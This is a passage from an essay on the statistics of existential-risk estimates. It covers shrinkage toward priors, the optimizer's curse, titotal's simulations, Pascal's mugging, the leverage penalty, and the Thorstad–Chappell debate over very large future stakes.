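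Smith also rejected Karnofsky's idea of relying on an intuitive prior. Anyone who can draw the curve of their prior can put it into the formula, whether or not they can justify it. Smith therefore found it odd that Karnofsky thought explicit calculations were rarely reasonable. He suspected that Karnofsky's intuitions were not really priors, writing that "a state of ignorance is not a probability distribution."

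The usual reply is that people have to act anyway. Smith quotes Nate Soares, then the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who argued that people must eventually turn all uncertainty into a probability to make a decision. Carlsmith made the milder point that people who care about the future often make "bets" about it through their actions, even if they never state a forecast. In terms of shrinkage, even someone who declines to put a number on an estimate's error implicitly chooses one. Taking a 10 percent estimate at face value means treating its error as zero, and ignoring the estimate means treating its error as infinite.

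Smith answered that he could make decisions without probabilities. He recommended looking at a question through several models, asking experts who think in different ways, and favouring projects whose results people can observe. Thorstad also notes that governments and companies planning 50 or 100 years ahead often compare scenarios without giving them probabilities. This is a fair answer to Soares, because a decision can be consistent with many probabilities and so does not show that the person who made it held any one of them.

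But the same fact makes the formula less demanding than Smith suggests. Suppose a project is worth funding only if the risk it addresses is above one in 1,000. For an estimate of 10 percent and the prior from the worked example, the mean falls below that level when the error is larger than about 1.5 factors of ten, or a factor of about 30. The funder therefore only needs to judge whether arguments of this kind are typically wrong by more or less than that, rather than find an exact figure. This judgement is still hard, but people can discuss it.

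The calculation can also include uncertainty about the size of the error. Suppose someone thinks the error is equally likely to be half an order of magnitude, one order or two. The three means are 2.7 percent, 0.4 percent and 0.053 percent, and their simple average is about 1 percent. This average is too high, because an estimate so far above the prior suggests a large error. An estimate of 10 percent is about 60 times as likely with the largest error as with the smallest. Weighting the three means using Bayes' rule lowers the average to about 0.13 percent.

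The equal weights are also a guess, as Smith could object, but they affect the mean less than the choice of error does. If the person had started out 90 percent confident in the smallest error, with 5 percent for each of the others, the mean would be about 0.6 percent. That differs from the mean under equal weights by a factor of five, whereas choosing the smallest error instead of the largest changes the mean by a factor of about 50. Both means depend on the prior of one in 100,000, and someone who doubts that prior has less reason to treat the high estimate as a mistake.

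## Correcting for having singled out the largest risk

People who estimate several existential risks usually pay most attention to the highest estimate. This adds a further error, because a risk can rank highest by being large or by being overestimated. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the top-ranked item tends to be overestimated even when the individual estimates are unbiased.

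Suppose that two threats each have a true risk of one in 1,000, and that each estimate is equally likely to be ten times too high or ten times too low. In three of the four equally likely outcomes, at least one estimate is one in 100. The highest estimate is therefore ten times too high three-quarters of the time, although each threat on its own is overestimated only half the time.

A longer list makes the problem worse. If three options have the same true value, the highest estimate is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the error. With 30 options, the average is about two standard deviations, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. If 30 threats were equally dangerous and the standard deviation of the error were a factor of 100, the highest estimate would be about 10,000 times too high.

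The curse weakens when the true values are far apart, because an error is then less likely to change the order. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, give figures for three options whose true values are equally spaced. As the spacing grows from one to three standard deviations of the error, the average overestimate falls from 0.54 to 0.07 standard deviations, and the chance that the best option ranks first rises from 73 to 98 percent. The original paper reported smaller overestimates because of a mistake in the simulation. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) compares corrections for the winners of randomised experiments and finds a similar pattern. Leaving the winner's estimate uncorrected worked best when the treatments differed greatly, though no method was best in every case.

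Smith and Winkler recommended combining each estimate with a prior before choosing, which they called "disciplined skepticism". When the prior and the errors follow bell curves, this gives the same shrinkage formula that Karnofsky used for charities.

### When a correction changes the ranking

An estimate can be far too high and still identify the best option. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, explains that the "curse" is expecting too much from the chosen option, and doesn't mean the choice was bad.

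If all the estimates have the same error and the same prior, shrinkage leaves their order unchanged. For example, if two estimates of 10 percent and 1 percent each have an error of one factor of ten, the earlier prior centred on one in 100,000 reduces their medians to 0.1 percent and about 0.03 percent. The first threat still ranks higher, but it now looks only about three times as dangerous as the second, instead of ten times.

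Unequal errors can change the order of the risks. With the same prior, an estimate of 10 percent with an error of two orders of magnitude shrinks to a mean of one in 1,900, while an estimate of 1 percent with an error of half an order of magnitude shrinks to about one in 230. The second threat should therefore rank higher, although its original estimate was ten times lower. Any estimate above about one in 1,400 with the smaller error would also outrank the 10 percent estimate.

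In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal simulated this kind of reversal with 30 imaginary charities. Their true effects had a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per million dollars. Half the charities were "grounded", with an estimate error of 50 lives, and half were "speculative", with an error of 200. The charity with the highest estimate was speculative 93 percent of the time. Choosing the grounded charity with the highest estimate instead would have saved nearly twice as many lives on average.

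The prior in this simulation was centred on zero, so shrinkage multiplied each grounded estimate by 0.8 and each speculative one by 0.2. A speculative charity needed an estimate four times as high as a grounded charity's to rank equally. With this correction, the top charity was grounded 90 percent of the time, and the choice between the two groups was right about 75 percent of the time. titotal could calculate the weights exactly because the simulation specified both the spread of true effects and the errors.

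A comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with boxes of gold coins. One box is reliably labelled as holding 50 coins. Someone has altered the label on each of nine other boxes by adding the roll of one 20-sided die and subtracting the roll of another. Those labels read 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. All nine boxes hold 45 coins, including the one marked 60, which looks best.

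Someone who knew only the labels and how the dice worked could have guessed this. The dice alone produce a variance of 66.5, and the nine labels have a variance of about 71.5, so very little of the variation can come from the boxes' contents. Shrinking the label of 60 towards the nine-box average of 48.6 gives about 49 coins, which is just below the reliable 50. People can see how much estimates of existential risk vary, but they don't know the distribution of the errors in those estimates.

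### One correction is enough

If an estimate has already been reduced for weak evidence using the right prior, reducing it again because it ranked largest would be a mistake.

Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection "Paradox" of Dawid's*, used simulated drugs to show that a given result needs the same correction whether or not it was selected for being the highest. The drugs' true effects had a variance of 1 and the measurement errors had a variance of 4, so the right correction was to multiply each result by 0.2. Senn simulated groups of ten drugs, taking a random drug from each of 500 groups and the drug with the highest result from each of another 500. The fitted multipliers were 0.19 for the random drugs and 0.20 for the drugs with the highest results, a difference due only to chance. The selected drugs' results shrank more in absolute terms because they were higher to begin with.

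The prior already describes the whole population from which the drugs came, so seeing nine more of them adds nothing. Similarly, an estimate of 10 percent for a threat should shrink by the same amount whether the threat ranked first out of ten or out of 1,000. A longer list exaggerates the top estimate more because it contains larger errors, which push that estimate higher. By the same reasoning, titotal warned against adding a correction for the curse to GiveWell's deworming estimate, which GiveWell had already reduced for the chance that luck had inflated the trial's result.

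Senn also showed what happens when the centre of the prior is uncertain. Suppose a drug's result is 3, the others in its class average 1, and the measurement variance is half the prior variance. With a fixed prior centred on zero, the best estimate is 2, regardless of the other drugs' results. If all the drugs in the class have the same unknown true effect, and there are 100 of them, the best estimate is about 1. The other results matter in the second case because they help to locate the centre. Similarly, if people do not know how dangerous a typical threat is, what they learn about other threats can properly change their estimate of the largest.

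### A simulation of 100 threats

titotal (2026), in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, applied the curse to existential risk. The simulation invents 100 threats, gives each a true probability of causing human extinction, adds an error, and picks the threat with the highest estimate. It then repeats this several thousand times.

The true probabilities follow a power law with an exponent of 2 and a floor of one in 10 million. Threats therefore become ten times rarer with every tenfold increase in probability, and about 90 percent have a true risk below one in a million. The errors are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale with a standard deviation of two factors of ten, so about two-thirds of the estimates lie within a factor of 100 of the truth. Estimates above 100 percent are capped at 100 percent.

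The top threat was typically estimated at about one in 100, when its true probability was about one in a million. The median overestimate was a factor of about 60,000. In one run, the top threat was estimated at 6.64 percent, and its true probability was 0.00002 percent, or one in five million.

titotal chose a power law because the sizes of many hazards, including earthquakes, wars and terrorist attacks, roughly follow one, often with exponents between 2 and 3. This is weak support, as the post acknowledges. A pattern in the sizes of earthquakes need not hold for the probabilities of extinction from different causes. But a power law has a long tail, which leaves wide gaps between the largest true values and makes it harder for errors to reorder them. Many other distributions would therefore make the curse worse.

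The error of two orders of magnitude came from the spread of answers in expert surveys. The figure of 100 threats was meant to include dangers that people had briefly considered and dismissed, such as runaway nanotechnology, because a different rough calculation might have put one of them on the published lists.

titotal then varied the assumptions:

| Change | Effect on the overestimate of the top threat |
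|---|---|
| 10 threats instead of 100 | Falls to a factor of about 1,000 |
| 1,000 threats | Rises to a factor of about a million |
| Exponent of 4 | Changes little |
| Exponent of 1.5 | Falls noticeably, but remains large |
| Error larger or smaller by one factor of ten | Rises or falls by a factor of roughly 100 |
| Every threat underestimated by a further factor of 1,000 | Remains at a factor of ten or more |

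Ranking more threats did little to find a more dangerous one. Reducing the error in the estimates from a factor of 1,000 to a factor of 100 also made little difference to the true danger of the top-ranked threat. When the error was only a factor of 10, however, the top-ranked threat was about ten times as dangerous as with the larger errors.

Combining several favourable changes (a very low exponent, only ten threats, an error of one factor of ten and a strong bias against predicting doom) turned the overestimate into an underestimate. The opposite extremes produced an overestimate by a factor of a trillion. That is impossible with a floor of one in 10 million and estimates capped at 100 percent, which limit any overestimate to a factor of ten million.

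Another run compared 50 grounded threats with 50 speculative ones. Their true risks came from the same distribution, but the estimates had errors of a factor of ten for the grounded threats and a factor of 100 for the speculative ones. The speculative threat with the highest estimate typically looked 175 times as dangerous as the grounded threat with the highest estimate, but its true risk was about a quarter as large.

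titotal compared this with Ord's table, where the risk from AI is 100 times the risk from nuclear war. Someone who thinks the AI estimate is much more uncertain could accept both of Ord's numbers as raw estimates and still reasonably conclude that nuclear war is the larger risk. The post does not say that Ord should conclude this, since it depends on how uncertain Ord thinks each estimate is.

### Why the overestimate is so large

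If a threat has an estimated risk of 1 percent, the estimate may be correct, or it may be ten times too high and the true risk 0.1 percent. In the simulation, threats with a true risk near 0.1 percent are ten times as common as those near 1 percent, and threats near 0.01 percent are 100 times as common. But an estimate is less likely to be wrong by a factor of 100 than by a factor of ten. The most probable true risk is the value at which these two effects balance.

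Let x be the true risk and y the estimate, both in powers of ten, so that 1 percent is −2. Let α be the exponent of the power law and s the error in factors of ten. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability of the error:

probability of x given y ∝ 10^(−(α − 1)x) × e^(−(y − x)²/(2s²))

Since 10 is about e^2.3, the first term is the same as e^(−2.3(α − 1)x). As x falls, the first exponent rises at a steady rate of 2.3(α − 1), while the second falls at a rate of (y − x)/s². The product is largest where the rates are equal:

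y − x = (α − 1) × 2.3 × s²

With an exponent of 2 and an error of one factor of ten, the correction is 2.3 factors of ten, so the estimate is about 200 times too high. Doubling the error quadruples the correction to 9.2 factors of ten, or a factor of 1.6 billion. This would reduce an estimate of 1 percent to a true risk of about 6 in a trillion, far below the floor, which is the smallest risk the simulation allows. Most threats estimated at 1 percent therefore have a true risk just above the floor.

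Astronomers make the same correction for what they call Eddington bias. *The Mass of Quasars* (2013) derives it for black holes. Light black holes outnumber heavy ones, so a high measured mass is more likely to be an overestimate than an underestimate. The correction can be small when measurements are good. For galaxy clusters, *Calibrating the Planck Cluster Mass Scale with Cluster Velocity Dispersions* (2017) combines a steep slope of 3 with an error of about 16 percent, and reduces the masses by only about 8 percent.

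Geneticists face a similar problem when they pick out the gene variants that seem to have the largest effects. They can use Tweedie's formula, described in *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse*, which calculates the correction from how quickly the number of estimates falls as the estimates get larger. The formula does not need a separate prior, but it does need a known error and enough estimates to measure that rate. The rate is easier to measure with the many estimates from a genome than with the eight named risks in Ord's table.

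For existential risks, the slope and the floor therefore have to be assumed. titotal points out that moving the floor does not change the typical overestimate. This holds in the simulation, because a higher floor raises the true risks and the estimates together, at least until the estimates reach 100 percent. But when someone corrects an existing estimate, that estimate stays the same whatever floor they assume. The next table applies the model to an estimate of 10 percent.

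| Exponent | Floor | Error, in factors of ten | Median true risk | Mean true risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 10 million | 1 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 170 |
| 2 | 1 in 10 million | 2 | 1 in 2.3 million | 1 in 32,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 100,000 | 2 | 1 in 35,000 | 1 in 2,800 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 1 in 440 | 1 in 120 |
| 1.5 | 1 in 10 million | 2 | 1 in 98,000 | 1 in 210 |

With an error of one factor of ten, the floor has almost no effect, and the mean is about 0.6 percent, close to the 0.4 percent from the earlier bell-curve prior. With an error of two factors of ten, the floor and the exponent largely determine the mean. Raising the floor from one in 10 million to one in 1,000, or lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.5, then raises the mean more than a hundredfold.

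The headline factor of 50,000 is also a median. In the second row of the table, the estimate is about 230,000 times the median true risk but only about 3,200 times the mean, and expected-value calculations use the mean.

The floor also affects whether AI or nuclear war ranks as the larger risk. Suppose Ord's 10 percent for AI has an error of two factors of ten and his 0.1 percent for nuclear war has an error of one. With titotal's floor, the mean risks are about one in 32,000 for AI and one in 14,000 for nuclear war, so nuclear war is the larger risk. With a floor of one in 100,000, they are about one in 2,800 for AI and one in 5,500 for nuclear war, so AI is the larger risk, as in Ord's estimates.

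titotal did have a reason for the low floor, which was to make the top estimates resemble those on published lists. With 100 threats and an error of two factors of ten, it produces a top estimate of about 3 percent. But if the error were only one factor of ten, a floor of about one in 60,000 would produce the same top estimate, and the typical overestimate would be roughly 100. The top of a list looks the same in both cases, so it cannot show whether the risks are tiny and the errors huge, or the risks larger and the errors smaller.

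### Objections and replies

The reader dan.pandori objected that the true risks in the simulation were too close together and the errors too large. Most of the true risks lay within two factors of ten, while the errors spanned about eight. These choices made large overestimates inevitable. In reply, titotal lowered both the exponent and the error to 1.5. The true risks then spanned seven factors of ten in an example run, and the median overestimate over many runs was still more than 100-fold. The formula gives a similar correction of 2.6 factors of ten, or about 400-fold.

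The reply shows that the curse can be serious under milder assumptions, but it also reduces the headline figure several hundredfold. titotal defended the assumption of large errors by noting that survey answers to some questions span 11 orders of magnitude. Part of that spread may come from different priors, as in the forecasting tournament, so the spread is an uncertain guide to the size of the errors.

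The same reader argued that an average of many people's estimates should be less noisy than one person's. The post answers that people in a community influence one another, and those who think doom is unlikely may leave. Even if discussion reduced an estimate that was 50,000 times too high by a factor of 100, the result would still be 500 times too high. Later groups may also have inherited an early overestimate, which could explain why AI, nuclear war and pandemics top so many lists even though a different threat usually ranks first in each run of the simulation.

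Another reader, Jack_S, thought this history implausible, arguing that several people had identified AI as a danger independently, often before anyone ranked it against other threats, and that researchers with different backgrounds, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, had come to take it seriously. The simulation also has no step in which new evidence changes an estimate, and its assumptions make large threats very rare. Only one simulated threat in 100,000 has a true risk above 1 percent, so a list of 100 has about a one in 1,000 chance of including one.

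In the post, titotal had anticipated the point about evidence. In medicine, further trials eventually expose a lucky result, but no experiment directly tests the probability of extinction, and titotal doubted that debate could take the place of experiments. Participants in the forecasting tournament had hardly changed their minds. But evidence can reduce the discount without settling the question. In the table, reducing the error on a 10 percent estimate from two orders of magnitude to one raises the mean risk from one in 32,000 to one in 170. If research on AI has reduced the error by that much, and the estimate has stayed near 10 percent, most of the discount disappears.

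Someone who estimated only the risk from AI might object that they never ranked anything. titotal replied that people ask about AI rather than supervolcanoes because others have already ranked AI highly, so a shared mistake can still affect the answer. A simpler reply is that, by Senn's argument, a high estimate needs the same shrinkage whether or not anyone has ranked it, if the prior is right.

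One complaint is that the correction lowers an estimate without any new information. titotal replied that ranking first is itself information, comparing this to an auction, where a sensible bidder allows for the fact that winning means everyone else thought the item was worth less. This is true if no prior has been applied yet, but once the estimate has been combined with the right prior, its rank adds no information.

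Jim Buhler asked whether such a prior exists when the options are very different. Someone who has studied many health charities has reason to doubt that a new one is far better than the rest. But that experience is little help in judging a project to prevent extinction, which might be much better or much worse than any health charity. A common prior for asteroids and AI is open to the same doubt, since the two have little in common except that either could end humanity.

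In the earlier article on charities, titotal gave part of an answer, which is that the weight on an estimate depends on the ratio between its error and the spread of true values in its class. Suppose estimates for speculative threats have errors twice as large as those for grounded threats, but the true risks also vary twice as widely, with both measured in factors of ten. Estimates in both classes then get the same weight, and with bell-curve priors centred on the same value, the medians would keep their original order. The run with grounded and speculative threats assumed that true risks vary equally in both classes. The surveys of experts cannot test this assumption because they measure only people's estimates.

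## Whether a discount holds when the stakes are enormous

A discount for weak evidence lowers the estimated probability of a catastrophe, but the expected loss also depends on how many lives are at stake. In one of the examples based on titotal's model, an estimate of 10 percent fell to a mean of one in 32,000. If 20 trillion people are yet to be born, as in Greaves and MacAskill's calculation, the expected loss is still 625 million lives. Nick Bostrom has suggested that the future could hold 10⁵² lives, in which case even a far larger discount would leave an enormous expected loss.

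### Pascal's mugging

Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term "Pascal's mugging" in 2007 for an extreme version of this problem. The name refers to Blaise Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes it worth believing in God. In Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Muggle*, a stranger in the street claims to run the universe as a computer simulation and offers to save an enormous number of lives in exchange for five dollars. The stranger is almost certainly lying. But someone who gives the offer a fixed probability, however low, and maximises expected value will have to pay if the number of lives is large enough, and the stranger can easily name a larger number.

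Karnofsky discussed the problem in the essay for GiveWell that argued for shrinkage. A common response to a wild claim is to allow a 99.99 percent chance that it is worthless. If the claimed value is X, its expected value is then:

0.0001 × X

This still grows in proportion to X, so the discount only raises the number that the mugger has to name.

Karnofsky's own answer was to let the uncertainty grow with the claim. Suppose that someone's experience of what their actions achieve gives them a bell-curve prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The claim of X is so rough that the true value could easily be 0 or 2X, so its error has a standard deviation of X. Weighting the prior and the claim by their inverse variances gives:

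(0 + X ÷ X²) / (1 + 1 ÷ X²) = X / (X² + 1)

For large claims this is just under 1/X, so a larger claim counts for less.

| Claimed value | With a 99.99% chance of error | With Karnofsky's adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.000001 |

Karnofsky thought this matched common sense. A threat to harm one person unless you hand over $10 is more plausible than a threat to harm 100 people, so it deserves more attention, and a threat to harm an unimaginable number deserves almost none.

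The result requires the error to grow with the claim. If the error had a standard deviation of 10 whatever the claim, the adjusted value would be X/101, which rises without limit as X grows. With this prior, the adjusted value of large claims shrinks only if the error grows faster than the square root of the claim. That assumption seems reasonable for a stranger's boast, but less obviously so for an estimate of the size of the future, which may rest on astronomers' counts of stars.

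### Thin and heavy tails

Karnofsky's result also depends on the shape of the prior's tail, the part far from its centre. A bell curve has a very thin tail. Its height ten standard deviations from the centre is about 2 × 10⁻²² of its height at the centre, so a prior with this shape all but rules out very large values before anyone looks at the evidence.

Charities have already achieved things that a bell-curve prior would make nearly impossible. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* (Steven Kaas, 2013) quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who pointed out that vaccination in poor countries saves lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical spending in rich ones. A bell curve gives a charity a one in tens of thousands chance of being more than four standard deviations better than the median, and a one in hundreds of billions chance of being more than seven.

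A less extreme prior is a bell curve on a scale of factors of ten. Suppose the typical action has a value of 1, with a standard deviation of one factor of ten, and a claim has an error of two factors of ten. A claim of a million then shrinks to a mean of about 130, and a claim of a trillion to about 2,100. The discount is severe, but the larger claim now has the higher mean. Karnofsky said his reasoning also fitted priors of this kind, and it does if the error also grows on this scale. If a claim of a trillion could easily be a trillion times too high, its mean falls to about 17, barely above the prior mean of 14.

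A power law, like the one in titotal's simulation, has a heavier tail still. Kaas gives an example in which a charity's value is the number of lives it saves per million dollars, with a minimum of 10:

chance of saving at least X lives = (10 ÷ X)^1.5

If the chance that a charity saves at least N lives is proportional to 1/N^1.5, it might have a one in 1,000 chance of saving at least 1,000 lives and a one in a million chance of saving at least 100,000. Multiplying each number of lives by its probability gives 1 and 0.1, so the larger possibility adds less to the expected value. If the power is 0.5 instead of 1.5, the chances become one in 10 and one in 100, and the products are 100 and 1,000. Larger possibilities then add more and more, and the expected value is infinite even before anyone makes a claim about the charity.

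For Karnofsky, the crucial question was whether the prior probability of an impact of at least X "falls faster than X rises". He thought that any reasonable prior that met this condition would support his broad conclusions, and that any prior that failed it would have strange and troubling implications. A fixed 99.99 percent chance of error fails it badly, because an offer to save a trillion lives is then just as likely to be genuine as an offer to save a thousand.

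Kaas objected that a prior has to come from some view of how the world works, so people cannot choose one just because it leads to sensible decisions. He also argued that a prior which meets the condition does not necessarily settle the matter. In the example with a power of 1.5, only one charity in a million saves at least 100,000 lives per million dollars, but most of the million are obviously not candidates. A donor who could narrow the list to 100 that included this charity, and picked one at random, would do at least as well in expectation as one who gave to a charity known to save 1,000 lives per million dollars.

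### The leverage penalty

One way to justify a falling prior is to penalise complicated hypotheses. If specifying a hypothesis takes 20 yes-or-no choices, or bits, its prior is 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. Yudkowsky invented the mugging to show that this does not work. Describing the stranger's story in full might well take more than 332 bits, which would make its prior less than 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and cancel an offer to save 10¹⁰⁰ lives. But the stranger could offer to save a googolplex of lives (1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros). That number takes only a few words to describe, so the penalty hardly increases.

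The economist Robin Hanson suggested a different reason for a falling prior. If the fates of X people depend on one person, very few people can be in that person's position. Someone chosen at random from everyone who ever lives therefore has a chance of roughly 1/X, or some small multiple of it, of deciding the fates of X people. Yudkowsky calls this a "leverage penalty". It makes the probability fall exactly as fast as the stakes rise, so an offer to save more lives is worth the same as an offer to save fewer. This puts the penalty on the boundary of Karnofsky's condition.

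The expected number of lives saved then depends only on the strength of the evidence. Suppose the stranger produces evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1,000. If the offer is to save X lives, and X is much larger than 1,000, the probability becomes about 1,000/X, so the expected number of lives saved is about 1,000 however large X is.

Yudkowsky was uneasy about this, because it stops people from learning. In his story, the stranger tears open the sky to prove the claim, and the listener still refuses to pay, since no experience could have a likelihood ratio of a googolplex. A few days later, a physicist finds simple equations that fit all the data on dark energy, but the listener has to reject them too, because they imply that humanity could have a googolplex of descendants.

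The penalty is easier to overcome for a future that fits within known physics. Yudkowsky supposes that the reachable universe could support about 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and that about 100 billion people live before its fate is settled. The prior probability of being one of those people is about 10⁻⁶⁸. Overcoming that prior takes about 226 bits of evidence, and human eyes send the brain around a million bits a second. People could therefore receive enough evidence, but most of what they see is equally likely whether or not a vast future depends on them.

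The penalty also favours any explanation in which people have less influence than they seem to. Kaas lists several, including that settling other stars is impossible, that some future technology makes extinction almost inevitable, and that people are living in a simulation. Mogensen observes in *Doomsday rings twice* that if this is the hinge of history, ordinary people who campaign for nuclear disarmament have some chance of decisively shaping humanity's future. Under the penalty, that is a reason for doubt. But the penalty, like MacAskill's prior for living at the hinge of history, gives no reason to think extinction unlikely.

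The leverage penalty also becomes another fixed discount for someone who is unsure whether it is right. If they give it 99 percent credence and give 1 percent to a view without any penalty, averaging the two views keeps about 1 percent of the original expected value.

### The exchange between Kaas and Karnofsky

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which worked on AI risk and relied on donations, paid for Kaas's essay. Kaas began by illustrating Karnofsky's point with a charity that wants to invent "metawidgets". Its work has a 50 percent chance of being worth 1, a one in 10,000 chance of being worth 100, and is otherwise worthless. A study then reports a value of 100. Half the time the study gives the true value, and otherwise its result is one of the three values at random, so it is four times as likely to report 100 if the true value is 100 as it is if the true value is something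 else. Even after this report, the possibility that the work is worth 1 contributes 12.5 times as much to the expected value as the possibility that it is worth 100.

Kaas argued that efforts to prevent extinction differ from this example because their potential value is much greater. Searches for large asteroids had cost about $100 million and had ruled out a roughly one in a million chance of extinction in the coming century. With ten billion people alive, that is $10,000 per life, ten times the $1,000 that Kaas assumed for the best aid charities. The searches would still be the better choice for anyone who thinks humanity's future is worth ten times as much as the lives of everyone now alive. Since asteroid estimates are well grounded, a discount for weak evidence would hardly change this.

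Shulman argued that Karnofsky's prior leads to an absurd conclusion. If humanity has a good chance of a long future, asteroid searches were immensely cost-effective. Under that prior, almost nothing is immensely cost-effective, so humanity must either end early or stay small.

Kaas also imagined a magical coin that always lands heads if a vast future is real and people can protect it, and is otherwise fair. Someone whose prior is 10⁻³⁰ would need about 100 heads in a row to reach even odds. Someone who would change their mind after 40 heads must have a prior of at least about one in a trillion. The test helps reveal what people believe, but it does not show that their belief is justified.

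Karnofsky replied that he agreed with the essay's title. He had never thought that shrinkage ruled out existential risk charities in general, only those that made no strong case for their work and relied on the size of the stakes. His prior concerned how much better one action could be than another, and did not assign a tiny probability to any particular event. If one project has a 10⁻¹⁰ chance of saving 10³⁰ lives and another has an even chance of saving one, comparing them on those figures may be wrong because it leaves out the second project's distant effects. The person saved may go on to help others, with a small chance of an enormous result.

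Kaas had estimated one such effect and found it small. If a country of 100 million people brings the settlement of space forward by a month, saving one of its people brings it forward by about 25 milliseconds on average. That is worth about as much as reducing the chance of extinction by one in billions of billions. The estimate covers only the speed of progress, and saving lives might also make the world more or less stable.

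Karnofsky denied that assigning a very low probability is necessarily overconfident. If someone promises to pick a random whole number between 1 and 10¹⁰⁰, each number has a prior of at most 10⁻¹⁰⁰. When the person announces the result, a listener can reasonably raise the probability of that number from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to more than 50 percent at once. Evidence can therefore overcome a tiny prior if it is much more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. A mugger's word is not such strong evidence, because a liar could say the same thing.

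The two agreed on the main practical points, that a possible vast gain neither disqualifies a project nor shows that it is a good one, and that donors should want evidence that a project is likely to help. They disagreed about how much evidence to demand and probably about whether the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had provided enough.

### Whether 1 percent is enough

The recent version of the dispute is about how easily someone can assign a modest probability to a vast future. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that many calculations leave out the risks that come later. Suppose humanity faces a 20 percent risk of extinction in every century. It would then survive four more centuries on average. Removing all of the present century's risk would raise that average to five, a gain of one century. The gain would also be one century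 if the risk were 1 percent per century, with the average rising from 99 to 100.

Bostrom assumed that a billion people would live on Earth for another billion years, and calculated that lowering existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point would be worth 100 million lives. Thorstad points out that humanity has even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long only if the risk stays below about two in a million per century. A generation that prevents one disaster can do little about the others.

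Thorstad applied this to a proposed biosecurity programme that would cost $250 billion and lower the risk of extinction from biological threats by 1 percent of its current level. The original estimates ranged from 13 cents to $1,600 per year of life saved. If the programme affects only the present century, the range becomes $250 to $3.1 million when the total risk is 20 percent per century, and $13 to $150,000 when it is 1 percent. The best health charities save a year of life for about $100. So people who think the future is very dangerous have less reason to pay for the programme than people who think only biological threats are serious.

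Preventing extinction can still be vastly valuable if humanity is in a time of perils, after which the risk falls and stays low. Thorstad thinks this hypothesis is probably false. Chappell (2025), in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, replies that "probably false" is not enough. If a project is worth 1 under a model that deserves 99 percent credence, and a million under a model that deserves 1 percent, its expected value is about 10,000. Almost all of this comes from the second model, unless some other possibility of similar size cancels it. Chappell draws on the flawed-argument formula of Ord and colleagues.

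One reader objected that someone who gives 10 percent to a very long future has to believe that extinction in some distant century is almost impossible, which also looks overconfident. The reader later withdrew the objection after realising that the risk per century only needs to fall in inverse proportion to the number of centuries humanity has survived. But the exact rate matters. If the risk is 1/N in the Nth century, starting with the second, humanity can expect to survive only about 17 of the next ten million centuries, compared with more than two million if the risk is a tenth as high in each century.

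The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, makes a bolder version of Chappell's argument. If there is a 0.01 percent chance that Bostrom's figure of 10⁵² future people is right, the expected number is 10⁴⁸, and lowering extinction risk by 10⁻²⁰ adds 10²⁸ expected lives. If Thorstad's corrections reduce this a hundredfold, 10²⁶ remain. Bentham's Bulldog also rejects the idea that probabilities fall in proportion to the stakes, arguing that any credence in a model where they do not will dominate the average.

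Thorstad calls this way of arguing the "nontrivial probability gambit". In his view, its users assign a probability of 1 percent or 0.01 percent to a bold claim without giving new evidence for it. Anyone can invent claims with enormous stakes, such as that everyone will be tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever. Thorstad would give that a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The time of perils is more plausible, but the versions that lead to the highest values combine three claims: that the risk is very high now, that it will fall by a factor of 10,000 or 100,000 within a few centuries, and that it will stay that low for a million years or more.

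Repeating the gambit also weakens it, because each use at 1 percent divides the expected value by 100. Twelve independent uses would reduce 10³⁰ future lives to an expected one million, far fewer than the number of people alive today, but would reduce 10⁵² only to 10²⁸. Whether the argument holds after a long series of doubts therefore depends on the initial number, which is itself speculative.

Chappell answered that his essay explained how to average over models and was not meant to prove that the time of perils deserves a probability of 1 percent. He also denied that Thorstad's low prior should be the default until someone refutes it, since people can reasonably disagree about what is plausible to begin with. Another participant pointed out that almost everyone wants humanity to survive and will work towards it, whereas nobody is working towards endless carols.

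Chappell dismisses Pascal's mugger much as Thorstad does, by giving the offer a vanishingly small probability, but he finds a long and safe future far more credible. Both accept that high stakes alone are not enough. Chappell is right about the arithmetic, but a credence of 1 percent, like any other probability, must depend on the size of the claim. Someone who gives 1 percent to 10³⁰ future lives cannot automatically give the same 1 percent to 10⁵², which is ten sextillion times as many.

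### Tarsney's model

*The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (Tarsney, 2022) uses numerical estimates to examine whether the importance of the future grows faster than people's ability to influence it shrinks. It compares spending $1 million on a good public health programme, which would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life, with spending the same amount on reducing existential risk.

For the second option, Tarsney assumed that if humanity devoted all its labour for the next thousand years, 10¹⁶ hours, to its own survival, it would raise its chance of surviving that period by at least one percentage point. A million dollars pays for about 20,000 hours, so it raises that chance by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. Tarsney considered this estimate very pessimistic, since the first efforts probably achieve more than the average.

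The benefit lasts until some later event cancels it. Humanity might die out from another cause, or another civilisation might arise that would have replaced it anyway. If such events happen at an average rate of r per year, and humanity stays on Earth with about six billion years of healthy life lived each year, the benefit is roughly:

2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 6,000,000,000 ÷ r = 0.00012 ÷ r

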